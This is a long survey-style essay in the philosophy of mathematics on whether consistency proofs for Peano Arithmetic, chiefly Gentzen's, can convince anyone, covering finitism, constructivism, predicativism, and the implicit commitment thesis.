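The standard ZFC proof that PA is consistent is a careful version of a simple argument: PA's axioms are true, so it has no false theorems and therefore cannot prove a contradiction. Philosophers call this a soundness argument. According to Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness Arguments for Consistency and Transmission Failure*, almost all of them agree that such arguments are valid, but they disagree about whether the arguments can improve anyone's epistemic position.

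Wright calls a proof "suasive" if someone with no opinion about its conclusion could reasonably trust its methods and, by following it, would gain compelling reasons to believe the conclusion. He thinks the soundness argument, which infers that PA is consistent from the truth of its axioms, generally isn't suasive, because anyone who seriously wonders whether PA is consistent is wondering, among other things, whether all its axioms are true. He makes an exception for someone who has never noticed that true axioms can't lead to contradictions. Michael Dummett, who had relied on the argument in a 1963 paper about Gödel's theorem, conceded that it is hardly "genuinely informative".

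Wright also observes that the same argument could once have been made for naive set theory, which assumes that every condition determines a set. Its axioms seemed true and its logic was sound. Then Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The argument could not have ruled this out, because it relied entirely on the confidence people already had in the axioms.

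The soundness argument is nontrivial in one respect, because it needs a notion of truth that PA can't define. A very cautious person might accept each axiom of PA separately but hesitate over the claim that they are all true, and that hesitation is logically significant. Someone who suspects that PA's induction axioms are meaningless has a more basic objection, because the argument assumes what they doubt.

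### Positions that a proof rules out

Waxman proposes another test for whether a proof is trivial. A proof is not trivial if a rational, well-informed person could have held some position on the subject before the proof appeared, but can't reasonably hold it once they know the proof. The test allows for a person who hasn't noticed all the consequences of their beliefs, because otherwise no proof could pass it.

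Gentzen's proof is not circular, because before 1936 a sensible person could have believed that PA is inconsistent while PRA with induction up to ε0 is consistent, or at least that PA is the riskier of the two because it allows induction on more complicated properties. We now know that a contradiction in PA would lead to one in PRA with induction up to ε0, so PA can't be the riskier theory.

The soundness argument fails the test. Formalizing it requires adding axioms about truth to PA. The resulting theory contains PA, so anyone who believes that theory is consistent will see at once that PA is too, and the argument rules out no reasonable position. Kreisel's ordering also fails, because anyone who understands its definition can see that induction along it is valid exactly when T is consistent. By contrast, Gentzen's metatheory does not contain PA, and nobody could have seen just by looking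 at the two theories that PA is consistent if the metatheory is. Proving this required Gentzen's full procedure for reducing derivations and assigning ordinals to them.

Passing the test does not establish much, however. Someone who distrusted PA but trusted induction up to ε0 now has to change their mind, and the proof doesn't determine whether they should come to trust PA or stop trusting the induction. One can also still suspect that, if PA is inconsistent, the fault lies with induction on complicated properties and not with the axioms for addition. The proof implies that Gentzen's metatheory would then be inconsistent too, but it doesn't show which of PA's axioms would be responsible.

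### What the skeptic can ask for

Michael Resnik's *On the Philosophical Significance of Consistency Proofs* (1974) argues that Gödel's second theorem prevents consistency proofs from answering a skeptic about mathematics, which Hilbert had hoped they would do. If a system is already as strong as any we are prepared to take seriously, we have no reason to trust the extra methods that its consistency proof needs, so the proof gains us nothing. For mathematics as a whole, or for a strong set theory, Resnik concludes that the skeptic is asking too much and that we should treat the axioms as hypotheses that further experience may lead us to revise.

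Wright mentions another possible response, inspired by Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. Perhaps we are entitled to rely on arithmetic because we find it so compelling, and this reliance is justified even without proof or evidence that arithmetic is consistent. Wright doesn't develop the idea, and it would not help persuade anyone who finds arithmetic less compelling than he does.

Resnik made an exception for proofs whose methods are different from the system's but not stronger. He noted that people had claimed this for the constructive consistency proofs of arithmetic. He thought that conditional proofs deserve the same scrutiny, because they too differ in what they assume. Most of them need only elementary number theory, but at the time nobody had proved without the theory of the real numbers that W. V. Quine's set theory ML is consistent if his earlier theory NF is. This would matter to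 someone with doubts about the real numbers.

Gentzen's metatheory fits Resnik's exception in one sense, since neither it nor PA contains the other. But a doubter also needs a positive reason to trust the different methods, and a formal comparison of theories can't provide one. Waxman, in a paper forthcoming in *Philosophia Mathematica*, disagrees with Gentzen here. He concludes that the proof is not trivial but falls short of a "real vindication", because he can find no well-motivated view of mathematics that supports induction up to ε0 without also supporting PA more directly.

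## Who could learn from the proof

Waxman reaches his verdict by asking who could learn from Gentzen's proof. People justify axioms from foundational standpoints, such as finitism and constructivism, which are informal conceptions of what mathematics is about or how one may reason in it. For the proof to teach someone that PA is consistent, their standpoint must justify induction up to ε0, since otherwise they have no reason to accept Gentzen's axiom. It must also not already justify PA by a shorter route, since they could then have accepted PA and its consistency without the proof.

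Most mathematicians already assume enough to prove Con(PA) without Gentzen's proof. They think of the natural numbers as only those reached from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. So if 0 has a property, and each number passes it to the next, they conclude that every number has it, whatever the property is. This is more induction than PA contains, and Con(PA) follows from it in a few lines. Only people with stricter views could learn from Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent.

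### Finitism

Tait identifies finitism with PRA, which is too weak for the proof because not even PA can prove the induction up to ε0 that it needs. As Zach presents Tait's argument, all serious reasoning about numbers presupposes at least finitism, so nobody can criticize it from a more secure position. Tait doesn't claim that this makes finitism absolutely secure. He also can't defend a stronger principle in the same way, because the argument applies only to the minimum that all such reasoning presupposes.

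Kreisel held that finitist reasoning extends beyond PRA. Suppose PRA proves that, for every number n, PRA has a derivation of A(n). In his view, a finitist, who accepts PRA's methods, may then accept A(n) for all n, even if PRA doesn't prove that general statement. This gives a stronger theory, to which the finitist can apply the same step. The finitist may repeat the step through infinitely many stages, provided they have first proved that the ordering of the stages has no infinite descent. Kreisel concluded that the finitary functions are exactly those that PA proves total.

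Tait rejected the first step. On his view, a finitist can't endorse all of PRA's function definitions at once, because a procedure that evaluates them all is not primitive recursive. Even if Kreisel is right, his finitist falls just short of the transfinite induction up to ε0 that Gentzen's proof needs. Waxman points out that Kreisel's method yields no more transfinite induction than PA does, and PA proves it only for ordinals below ε0.

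Hilbert's own school may have been more generous than either of them. In his mid-1920s dissertation, Wilhelm Ackermann used induction up to ω^(ω^ω), which is beyond PRA, and there is no record of Hilbert or Bernays objecting. In *Finitism Revisited*, Arana (2026) quotes Hilbert's 1934 reply to Gödel, which said that Gödel's result did not defeat his proof theory and showed only that more advanced consistency proofs must exploit the finitist standpoint in a "sharper" way. A year later, Bernays wrote in a note added to a survey article that Gentzen had met the fundamental demands of that standpoint.

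According to *Takeuti’s proof theory in the context of the Kyoto School*, Gentzen considered both his ordinals and the induction on them finitary because they are concrete. Chow adds that Gentzen thought this induction was more complicated than the usual argument that a descending sequence of natural numbers must end, but not different in character. The ordinals are concrete, since each is a finite string of symbols. But the claim that no sequence of them descends forever is about infinitely many strings, and it needs a separate argument.

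### Takeuti's argument for descent

The Japanese logician Gaisi Takeuti tried to supply that argument. Darnell and Thomas-Bolduc, in *Takeuti’s Well-Ordering Proof*, reconstruct its first steps, which are easiest to follow on the descending sequence from the section on Gentzen's proof:

ω·2 + 3, ω·2 + 2, ω·2 + 1, ω·2, ω + 1000, ω + 999, …, ω, 7, 6, …, 0

Takeuti's first tool, the 1-eliminator, removes the natural number at the end of each ordinal and skips repetitions. This leaves

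ω·2, ω, 0

Here the multiples of ω are 2, 1 and 0, and a descending sequence of natural numbers has to end. No multiple can stay the same forever either, because the natural number next to it falls at every step until the multiple changes. For example, once the sequence reaches ω + 1000, the ω can last for at most 1,000 more steps. So the original sequence also ends, and the same reasoning works for every descending sequence that starts below ω^2.

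The 2-eliminator removes the part below ω^2 from each ordinal. While the remaining part stays the same, the removed parts form a descending sequence below ω^2, which must end, by the result just proved. This shows that every descending sequence starting below ω^3 ends, and further eliminators do the same for ω^4, ω^5 and so on.

Chow's informal argument led to uncomputable sequences because, in general, no program can determine when an entry has changed for the last time. An eliminator only has to find the next change, which it can do by waiting, so the new sequence is computable if the original is.

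Darnell and Thomas-Bolduc found a small gap in Takeuti's text. In the case of ω^n, he assumed without a concrete justification that descending sequences from smaller ordinals end, which is itself a bit of transfinite induction. They closed the gap by writing out the chain of eliminators, which takes n − 2 steps for any given n. Above ω^ω, the method has to build eliminators from other eliminators, using nested recursions that get deeper as the ordinals approach ε0.

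Tait can't accept this as finitary, because nested recursion goes beyond PRA. Hilbert and Bernays probably could, since their 1939 textbook lists nested recursion among the methods of finitist mathematics. Takeuti called his position the Hilbert–Gentzen finitist standpoint, which allows thought experiments about operations on concretely given sequences and about operations on those operations. Darnell and Thomas-Bolduc think the proof conforms to this standpoint, but say that a philosopher today who wants to justify arithmetic would need a more principled defence of it.

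Takeuti's standpoint is probably the best candidate for passing Waxman's test, and Waxman's case against finitism doesn't cover it, since that case deals with Tait and Kreisel. The standpoint supplies induction up to ε0 without assuming that a formula with many quantifiers is true or false of each number. Its weak point is that reaching ε0 requires accepting operations on operations at every finite level together. PA can prove, for any particular tower of ω's, that descending sequences below it end, so a reader who accepts the eliminators only level by level gets nothing that PA lacks.

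A reader who accepts this has no obvious reason to stop at ε0, because Takeuti's method continues beyond it. That isn't a fault under Waxman's test, since more induction on ordinals is not the same as a direct justification of PA. But the reader then accepts much more than the word "finitism" suggests.

### Constructivism

Constructivists accept that something exists only if they have a way to construct it. Their usual theory of arithmetic is Heyting arithmetic (HA), and Waxman thinks someone who relies on HA couldn't learn from Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent. The proof uses induction up to ε0, which HA can't prove because PA can't, and HA proves nothing that PA doesn't. Anyone who trusts HA can also use the double-negation translation, which is far shorter than Gentzen's proof, to conclude that PA is consistent.

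Stronger constructive theories, such as Per Martin-Löf's type theory, easily prove induction up to ε0. But Martin-Löf's theory includes HA, because it has a type of natural numbers with induction for every property the theory can express. Constructive versions of set theory include HA too. Solomon Feferman has said that constructive reasoning can justify Gentzen's induction. Waxman doesn't deny this, but he objects that constructivists who accept that reasoning could have reached Con(PA) sooner through HA.

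A possible reply starts from Gödel's position in 1933, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he hoped to found arithmetic on constructive methods that go beyond finitism but stop short of full intuitionism. His main objection to intuitionism was that its reading of "if A, then B" is circular, which also worried Gentzen. HA's formulas can nest conditionals to any depth, so someone who shares Gödel's objection has no direct reason to accept HA.

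Gödel's later functional proof gave such a person something else to rely on, a theory called T that has functions of functions but no quantifiers. Waxman suspects that this proof also escapes the charge of circularity, but he doesn't know whether any standpoint supports T without supporting PA more directly. A constructivist who accepts computable operations of every finite level but rejects the intuitionist "if–then" seems to hold such a standpoint. But it is hard to explain why all these operations are well defined without using the kind of reasoning Gödel wanted to avoid.

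### Predicativism

Predicativists reject definitions that pick out a set by referring to a totality that already contains it. They take the natural numbers as given and build sets of numbers in stages, defining each new set only in terms of earlier ones. The stages can continue past the finite ones, but only along orderings that predicativists have already proved free of infinite descent. In the 1960s, Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently calculated that this process reaches exactly the ordinals below one called Γ0, which is much larger than ε0.

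Predicativism therefore has all the induction that Gentzen's proof needs, but it also starts from PA. Feferman's analysis explicitly takes for granted the conception of the natural numbers that PA describes, so someone who doubts PA can't begin the construction.

The natural reply is to start from a weaker theory. Feferman and Thomas Strahm studied unfolding, a general method for working out what a person who accepts a theory is implicitly committed to. Unfolding PA led to the theory that Feferman and Schütte had found, but unfolding a finitist theory of arithmetic yielded only the strength of PRA. Predicativism thus supplies either too much or too little, depending on the starting theory. A theory between the two might be a better starting point, but Waxman knows of none with an independent philosophical motivation.

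Waxman admits that he has no conclusive argument that every standpoint fails. He has examined the most promising candidates, but someone could propose another. He also concedes that his test depends on a view of justification that some would call old-fashioned, in which reasons for axioms come from an underlying philosophy. Many people hold mathematical beliefs without such a philosophy, and the best-known recent doubters of arithmetic are hard to classify as finitists, constructivists or predicativists.

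### Voevodsky and Nelson

Chow classifies readers by what they already believe. Those who think that every arithmetical formula is either true or false of each number should find the proof in ZFC convincing. Those who don't think this, but do believe that computable descending sequences of ordinals below ε0 come to an end, should be convinced by Gentzen's proof. Those who trust a modest base theory together with the Bolzano–Weierstrass principle can use Friedman's reduction. Chow is more optimistic about Gentzen's proof than Waxman is because he doesn't ask where the belief about descending sequences comes from.

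Like the reader Gentzen had in mind, Voevodsky was uneasy about undecidable properties, but he saw no good reason to believe the induction. Chow considers whether Voevodsky's real complaint was that the usual justification isn't constructive. A sequence of ordinals that never increases eventually stops changing, but in general nobody can compute when. Chow replies that rejecting all uncomputable mathematics would mean giving up a lot, since RCA₀, the theory of computable mathematics, can't even prove Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

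There is also a more direct answer to this complaint. Gentzen's reduction produces strictly descending sequences, so no term repeats, and one can find where such a sequence ends by following it until it stops. Takeuti uses eliminators to explain why it must stop, without using undecidable properties. Voevodsky could still have refused to accept all the levels of eliminators at once, but he made a different objection in his lecture.

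Nelson went much further and rejected PRA as a whole. The contradiction he announced and withdrew in 2011 was in a small fragment of PRA. Gentzen's metatheory contains PRA, so his proof could give Nelson no reason to believe its conclusion. Waxman still regards Nelson's position as coherent, since nobody could call Nelson irrational or badly informed. Chow notes that Nelson thought "demonstrably consistent" systems were possible, so he did not reject consistency proofs in general, but a proof he accepted would have had to start from assumptions much weaker than PRA.

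### Readers no proof can reach

Nelson called himself a formalist, and Chow imagines a stricter one named Stefan, who can check any formal derivation but insists that its symbols mean nothing. To him, Con(PA) is only a string, not a claim about derivations in PA, and Gentzen's proof shows only that certain rules produce that string from certain other strings. If someone showed Stefan a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA, he would agree that PA is inconsistent, but no derivation could convince him that PA is consistent, so if it is, he can never settle the question.

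This has serious drawbacks for Stefan. Suppose a computer searches for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². Everyone else knows that the search will fail, because the square root of 2 is irrational. Stefan can say only that such searches have always failed so far. He also can't explain why mathematicians are so good at predicting what will happen when people manipulate symbols by rules. Chow calls this success the unreasonable soundness of mathematics.

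Chow doubts that many mathematicians are strict formalists. Anyone who can follow the rule "start with 0 and keep writing S in front" can see that it will never produce a string that contains ∧. But seeing this requires reasoning about all the strings the rule can produce, which Stefan doesn't allow himself to do. People who accept some reasoning of this kind must decide how much of it to accept, and whether they can learn from a consistency proof depends on how much they accept.

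Chow's other imaginary doubter, Ulphia, accepts some reasoning about symbols, but only when the numbers involved are small enough to be practical. She finds Con(PA) meaningless, but she understands the claim that PA has no derivation of a contradiction with fewer than, say, a billion symbols. A proof of that claim from principles she trusts would show her that looking for a contradiction that short is a waste of time. Pavel Pudlák and others conjecture that in weak theories such proofs must be much longer than the derivations they rule out. If they are right, any proof short enough to show Ulphia would rule out only contradictions far shorter than the proof itself.

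### The price of giving up the numbers

In *The price of mathematical scepticism*, Levy (2022) argues that people who stop believing in the natural numbers can't simply go on believing that PA is consistent. He holds that only proof and intuition can justify a mathematical belief, and that the failure of many clever people to find a contradiction doesn't count as justification. The intuition behind PA is that the notion of a natural number is perfectly clear, so every statement about all numbers is objectively true or false. For anyone who accepts this, PA's axioms are true and PA is consistent.

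According to Levy, anyone who doesn't accept the proof must doubt that PA is consistent, unless they accept either induction up to ε0 or the higher-order constructions of Gödel's functional proof. They must even doubt that every derivation of a contradiction in PA would be longer than 10^(10^100). Levy similarly argues that people who doubt that the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value should also doubt the consistency of third-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of sets of numbers.

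A key premise is that one can't accept only part of an intuition. Levy uses it against the view that Goldbach's conjecture, which has one unbounded quantifier, is definitely true or false, while the twin prime conjecture, which has two, might not be. He says that if the intuition about numbers is unreliable, both are in doubt. Voevodsky held a position similar to the one Levy rejects. He was comfortable with properties that a program can decide and worried about those it can't.

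This premise is open to question. Levy's intuition combines the claim that the notion of a natural number is clear with the claim that statements about all natural numbers therefore always have a definite truth value. Someone might find the first obvious but hesitate over the second, especially for statements with many quantifiers. Levy's rule forbids this hesitation without addressing the reason for it, which is that no calculation can settle such statements.

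His argument is most effective against philosophers who deny that numbers are real but still take PA's consistency for granted. It has little force against Voevodsky, who had already stopped taking it for granted. Levy reports that the finitist Reuben Goodstein also doubted PA's consistency, and that Gentzen, Paul Lorenzen and Rózsa Péter doubted the consistency of second-order arithmetic. Levy's exception for those who accept induction up to ε0 matters most to such doubters. But Levy doesn't say who could accept such induction without already believing in the numbers, so he leaves Waxman's question unanswered.

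### Consistency proofs for stronger theories

Logicians have extended Gentzen's method to theories far stronger than PA. Waxman thinks that a standpoint is less likely to supply too much here, but he leaves the question open. The most important target is second-order arithmetic, or Z₂, which extends PA with variables for sets of numbers and, for every formula, an axiom that the numbers satisfying it form a set. A well-studied part of Z₂, called Π¹₁-CA, has these axioms only for formulas that begin with "for every set X" and contain no other quantifiers over sets.

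Many constructivists consider even these axioms circular, because the set being defined is one of the sets that X ranges over. They therefore have no direct reason to accept Π¹₁-CA. With PA, they could rely on the double-negation translation into HA, but translating Π¹₁-CA doesn't help them, because the translated axioms still define sets by referring to all sets.

Martin-Löf's type theory avoids circular definitions of this kind, but a version of it can still prove that Π¹₁-CA is consistent. This version has one universe, which is a type whose members are themselves types, and types of trees in which every branch is finite. Anton Setzer calculated an upper bound on its strength, and Levy notes that type theories of this kind are weaker than Z₂. A constructivist who accepts universes and trees can therefore learn from the proof that a classical theory they would never have accepted is consistent.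 Waxman could not find an audience like this for Gentzen's original proof.

Michael Rathjen has pursued this as a new version of Hilbert's program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the aim is to determine which parts of classical mathematics can be proved consistent from a constructive point of view, with type theory as the metatheory. As in Gentzen's proof, the only step beyond PRA is the claim that no computable sequence descends forever in a particular ordering. For strong theories the orderings are extremely complicated, and few people can judge whether that claim is evident.

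Feferman complained that such a result "tells us nothing about what constructive principles are involved" in justifying the ordering. A proof in type theory avoids this complaint because its principles are explicit and a reader can consider them one at a time. Takeuti's justification for Π¹₁-CA is harder to assess. He extended his ideas about concrete sequences to a system of notations called ordinal diagrams, which he used to prove Π¹₁-CA consistent. Darnell and Thomas-Bolduc think one can either conclude that a modified Hilbert's program has been very successful or worry that a standpoint which leads so far into the infinite is no longer finitist.

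Nobody has yet found a proof of this kind for the whole of Z₂. Consistency proofs exist, but Levy argues that they would not help a reader who believes in the natural numbers but doubts the totality of all sets of numbers. The proofs by Tait and Jean-Yves Girard define a property by quantifying over all sets of numbers, the totality this reader doubts. Clifford Spector's proof uses bar recursion, a powerful way of defining functions of functions, and Levy thinks such a reader is unlikely to accept that either.

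## Whether accepting a theory already commits one to its consistency

Waxman's test excludes readers who already have a shorter route to Con(PA) than Gentzen's proof. Many philosophers think everyone who accepts PA has such a route, and that it requires no proof. They argue that if you believe the axioms of PA, you can't sensibly leave open whether those axioms lead to a contradiction. You would then learn nothing about PA's consistency from Gentzen's proof that you weren't already committed to.

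This is the implicit commitment thesis. The commitment is implicit because a consistent PA does not prove Con(PA), so no amount of deduction from the axioms will bring it out. The thesis has a weak and a strong form:

- Weak: accepting T commits you to Con(T).
- Strong: accepting T commits you to T's soundness, as expressed by reflection principles.

The strong form usually concerns the uniform reflection principle, which says, for each formula φ:

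∀x (Prov_T(⌜φ(x)⌝) → φ(x))

In words: if T proves that a particular number has the property φ, then that number has it.

The choice between the two forms matters for Gentzen's proof. For each n, PA proves induction up to the tower of n ω's, and PA also proves that it does this for every n. From this, uniform reflection yields that for every n, induction up to the tower of n ω's holds, which amounts to induction up to ε0. Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, note that the converse also holds, so the two principles are equivalent over PA. The strong thesis therefore gives anyone who accepts PA both Gentzen's axiom and his conclusion, while the weak thesis gives only the conclusion, from which the axiom doesn't follow.

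Neither form can be right for every theory. The earlier theory U, PA plus the negation of Con(PA), is consistent if PA is, but it proves its own inconsistency, so anyone who accepted U and added Con(U) would have a contradiction. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, uses this example against versions of the thesis that cover all consistent theories. Walter Dean, who named the thesis, had limited it to ω-consistent theories, which excludes U. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, like U, it proves that some number has a property but also proves of each particular number that the number lacks that property. Halbach objects that people must be able to tell whether the thesis applies to the theory they accept. Since ω-consistency is stronger than consistency, anyone who could tell would already know more than the weak thesis would let them conclude.

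### The argument from certainty

Solomon Feferman described reflection as a way to find out "what one ought to accept, on the same fundamental grounds", when one accepts a theory. The obvious grounds are that the axioms are true and that logic preserves truth. This is the soundness argument again, and it requires a theory of truth that PA doesn't contain. Someone who uses it draws an explicit conclusion from PA and the theory of truth together.

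*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) gives an argument that does not use the concept of truth. You are mathematically certain of a claim if you have no mathematical reason to doubt it. Suppose you are certain of the axioms of S but have a reason to doubt the sentence "if S proves φ, then φ".

1. There must then be some plausible scenario in which S proves φ and φ fails.
2. If φ fails and follows from the axioms, some axiom fails too.
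3. You therefore have a reason to doubt the axioms, contrary to the assumption.

When φ is 0 = 1, this makes you certain of Con(S). Brauer's example of a theory beyond mathematical doubt is Robinson arithmetic, which has a few axioms for addition, multiplication and order, and no induction. The argument is less secure for PA, which has infinitely many axioms. Step 2 requires certainty that all the axioms hold, and you can be certain of each one without being certain of that. Brauer requires you to grasp the axioms under a single description and accept them as described, which solves the problem only for people who have done so.

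Brauer also doubts that the argument extends to theories we hold with much less than certainty. If it did, nobody could ever be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. That notion of justification is very strict, since it would mean that nobody was justified in believing naive set theory before Russell found the paradox. The argument does not commit someone who is only fairly confident of PA to Con(PA).

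### Relying on consistency, being entitled to it, and proving it

A less demanding defence of the thesis starts from Crispin Wright's work on what people may assume without evidence. When you check the time on your watch, you presuppose that the watch works. Wright holds that we are entitled to a presupposition of an inquiry if we have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. He thinks this entitles us to rely on the presupposition, but not to believe it.

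Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, thinks that one can get from relying to believing. He describes a mathematician who believes every theorem of PA, has good grounds for the axioms, and has never thought about consistency. She relies on Con(PA) all the same, since a contradiction would force her to change her axioms. She then reflects in three stages:

1. She notices that she is disposed to accept whatever PA proves.
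2. She realises that a contradiction in PA would wreck her whole project. She must now either become less confident in PA or believe that it is consistent.
3. She learns how to code derivations as numbers, and so comes to believe the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

Horsten says that if she keeps her full confidence in PA at the second stage, she is entitled to believe that PA is consistent, and can even know it. But she has not justified that belief, because nothing in her reasoning is evidence for consistency.

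We can therefore distinguish three attitudes to Con(T). Someone who merely relies on it uses T and would revise T if a contradiction appeared. Someone who is entitled to it may believe it without an argument. Someone who has proved it, in the relevant sense, has derived it from premises they had reason to believe.

The entitlement Horsten describes depends on the mathematician's grounds for accepting the axioms. If you trust a guru only because you assume he is holy, noticing that you rely on him doesn't entitle you to believe that he is reliable. Horsten also doesn't think reflection must lead to belief. He knows mathematicians who, on realising that they rely on the consistency of ZFC, would accept ZFC more cautiously, with no visible change in their work. He therefore rejects Feferman's "ought" and defends only the claim that one can come to know Con(PA) through such reflection.

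A critic should challenge the second stage. The mathematician has found that her full belief in PA conflicts with her open mind about its consistency. She could resolve the conflict by giving up either one. Horsten's only reason for keeping the belief in PA is that she was justified in it to begin with, so her new belief in PA's consistency can be no better supported than her belief in PA.

### Accepting a theory and stopping there

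Dean's case against the thesis is that some people have good reasons for accepting a theory which are not reasons for accepting anything beyond it. He calls such a theory epistemically stable. One of his two examples is PRA, as Tait's finitist accepts it. For this person the strong thesis has a startling consequence, which already appears with elementary arithmetic, or EA, a theory weaker than PRA. Let φ be any formula, and let ψ(n) be the sentence

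[φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx))] → φ(n)

For each n, EA proves ψ(n) by using modus ponens n times, and EA can prove that this works for every n. Uniform reflection for EA then gives ψ(n) for all n, which is PA's induction axiom for φ. So a commitment to uniform reflection would take the finitist from PRA to PA, and applying reflection again would give them Con(PA). If finitists had this commitment, they could all quickly reach Gentzen's conclusion, and Waxman could have dismissed finitism much faster.

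Tait's finitist can refuse to commit to PRA's consistency, since they accept each principle of PRA but can't formulate the claim that all of them are valid. Brauer agrees, but replies that the thesis that accepting a theory commits one to its consistency was only about people who accept the theory under a description of the whole. This reply defends the thesis by conceding that it doesn't apply to finitists.

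Dean's other example comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA captures exactly the arithmetical truths we can perceive directly from our grasp of the natural numbers, or derive from other such truths. To see that Con(PA) is true, we must read it as a coded statement about derivations, and Isaacson thinks the concepts this requires go beyond arithmetic. Brauer grants that a very clever animal might accept PA without a concept of proof, and would then not be committed to Con(PA). Human beings have that concept or can acquire it, so he restricts the thesis to creatures like us. The restriction is reasonable, but the commitment then comes from accepting PA and knowing what a proof is, and Isaacson never denied that the two together could lead beyond PA.

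### Positions in between

Nicolai and Piazza divide the commitment into a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part, which they call the semantic core, includes the statement that all the axioms of the theory are true. Everyone who accepts the theory, including Tait's finitist, is committed to this part. The variable part depends on why the person accepts the theory, and may include reflection principles. The core proves no new sentences of arithmetic, so it doesn't prove Con(PA). The argument that true axioms can't lead to a contradiction needs induction on statements about truth, which the core doesn't allow. On this account, even the weak thesis fails for some people who accept PA.

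Cezary Cieśliński proposes, in Horsten's summary, that if you accept a theory, you should regard everything it proves as believable. Cieśliński shows that for suitable theories the reflection principle is then believable too, and he allows you to accept it unless you have overriding reasons not to. This matters to philosophers who hold that sentences like "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" say all there is to say about truth. *Reflecting on believability* explains that those sentences alone don't prove general laws, such as the law that a conjunction is true exactly if both its parts are, but do so together with uniform reflection.

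Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment*, argue for the strong thesis from two modest-looking principles. The first, invariance, says roughly that your commitments don't change when you restate your theory with different axioms, as long as elementary reasoning shows that the old theory proves the new ones. The second says that if elementary reasoning shows that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of yours, you are committed to "for every x, φ(x)". According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), neither principle needs to take you beyond your theory if you adopt it alone. Together they yield uniform reflection:

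1. For any numbers n and m, T proves "if n codes a derivation of φ(m), then φ(m)". If n does code one, T proves φ(m), and if it doesn't, T can verify that by calculation.
2. By invariance, you may add all these sentences to T as axioms without changing your commitments.
3. By the second principle, you are committed to the generalization over all n and m, which is uniform reflection for φ.

The second principle closely resembles the generalizing step that Kreisel allowed his finitist and Tait rejected, so anyone who sides with Tait will reject the principle too. The derivation is valuable because it reduces a vague question about what acceptance involves to a precise question about a single generalization.

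### Repeating the step

If accepting PA commits you to Con(PA), you should accept PA + Con(PA), and then the consistency of that theory, and so on. Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939. Let T₀ be PA and each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus Con(Tₙ). Their union, T_ω, doesn't prove its own consistency either, so the process continues with T_(ω+1), which is T_ω plus Con(T_ω).

The finite stages need no choices, but stating Con(T_ω) requires a program that lists the axioms of T_ω, and different programs can yield very different consistency sentences. Turing found that one can hide any true universal checkable sentence A in the program. The program checks the numbers 0, 1, 2, … for a counterexample to A. As long as it finds none, it adds the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. If it ever finds one, it adds the axioms of T_(ω+1) instead. (A program can refer to itself in this way by a standard trick.) Then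 T_(ω+1) proves A:

1. If A were false, T_ω would include T_(ω+1), and therefore Con(T_ω).
2. By Gödel's second theorem, T_ω would then be inconsistent.
3. But Con(T_ω) is an axiom of T_(ω+1), so A is true.

Because A is true, the program never finds a counterexample, and T_ω is the theory we wanted. But only someone who already knows that A is true can know this, so the proof has the same defect as the one based on Kreisel's ordering. Feferman showed in 1962 that with uniform reflection in place of consistency, some path leads to every true sentence of arithmetic, but finding the right path is as hard as finding the truths.

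The usual remedy is the predicativists' rule that an earlier stage must prove that the ordering has no infinite descent. Halbach says that one can then start from PA and reach at least every level below ε0. If each step also adds a notion of truth, the process extends to Γ0, the limit of predicativism.

A finitist who accepts only the weak thesis can't use progressions to avoid Gentzen's assumption. Ulf Schmerl proved that adding consistency statements to PRA at every stage below ε0 yields exactly the universal checkable theorems of PA. One more consistency statement then yields Con(PA). But to trust all these stages, the finitist needs to know that they have no infinite descent, which is induction up to ε0.

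Halbach also describes reasonable-looking theories that reflection makes inconsistent. One of them adds to PA a truth predicate that obeys the usual laws for "not", "and" and "for every", even for sentences that themselves contain the word "true". This theory proves nothing new about numbers. Its reflection process adds the statement that all the theory's theorems are true, then does the same for each resulting theory. Every finite stage proves only true sentences of arithmetic, but the union of the finite stages is ω-inconsistent, and the stage after that is inconsistent. Another of his examples has infinitely many truth predicates, none of which applies to sentences containing itself, and is inconsistent with its own reflection principle. If the strong thesis held for these theories, anyone who accepted one of them would be committed to an inconsistent theory, and so to every sentence in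 its language.

Both examples involve truth, and Halbach is still looking for natural theories that break down after many rounds of plain reflection. If PA is sound, it will not break down this way, because every reflection principle along a genuine path is then true. Halbach suspects more broadly that implicit commitment "is a delusion". He thinks people tacitly assume a structure that satisfies the axioms, or a theory of truth, construct an informal soundness proof, and then forget the assumption. This fits the cases above, where each argument from PA to Con(PA) used something that PA lacks, such as the concept of proof or a generalization over all derivations.

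### What a proof can still add

Tyler Burge wrote in 1998 that our belief in the consistency of arithmetic is probably knowledge, but that "no proof of it adds significantly to the ground for our belief". If the strong thesis is true, his claim about proof is right for anyone who fully accepts PA. A proof from a stronger theory can even give weaker grounds for believing a theory consistent than accepting that theory does. Brauer gives the example of Zermelo set theory, which is roughly ZFC without replacement and choice. ZFC proves it consistent, but someone who is certain of Zermelo's axioms and unsure about replacement would get less assurance from that proof than from the commitment they already have.

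A proof could give a justification to someone who is only entitled to Con(PA), but Wright's second condition limits how often this can happen. The entitlement exists only if every attempt to justify Con(PA) rests on presuppositions that are no more secure. A reader who finds induction up to ε0 more secure than PA therefore lacks the entitlement and has a use for Gentzen's proof, while a reader who doesn't may keep the entitlement but gains little from the proof.

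Someone who uses PA as a tool and has no opinion about its consistency has more to gain from a consistency proof, provided they believe its premises. On Isaacson's position, accepting PA alone doesn't commit a person to Con(PA), but it also gives them no reason to accept induction up to ε0, which the proof assumes and PA doesn't prove either.

There may also be reasons to accept Con(PA) that come neither from commitment nor from a single proof. In *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, Cheng (2026) defends choosing PA + Con(PA) over PA + ¬Con(PA), using criteria such as how well a theory fits into the hierarchy of stronger theories and how successful it is in practice. Cheng is replying to pluralists, who think that incompatible extensions of PA can be equally legitimate. Cheng assumes that PA is consistent, so the argument isn't meant for people who doubt it.

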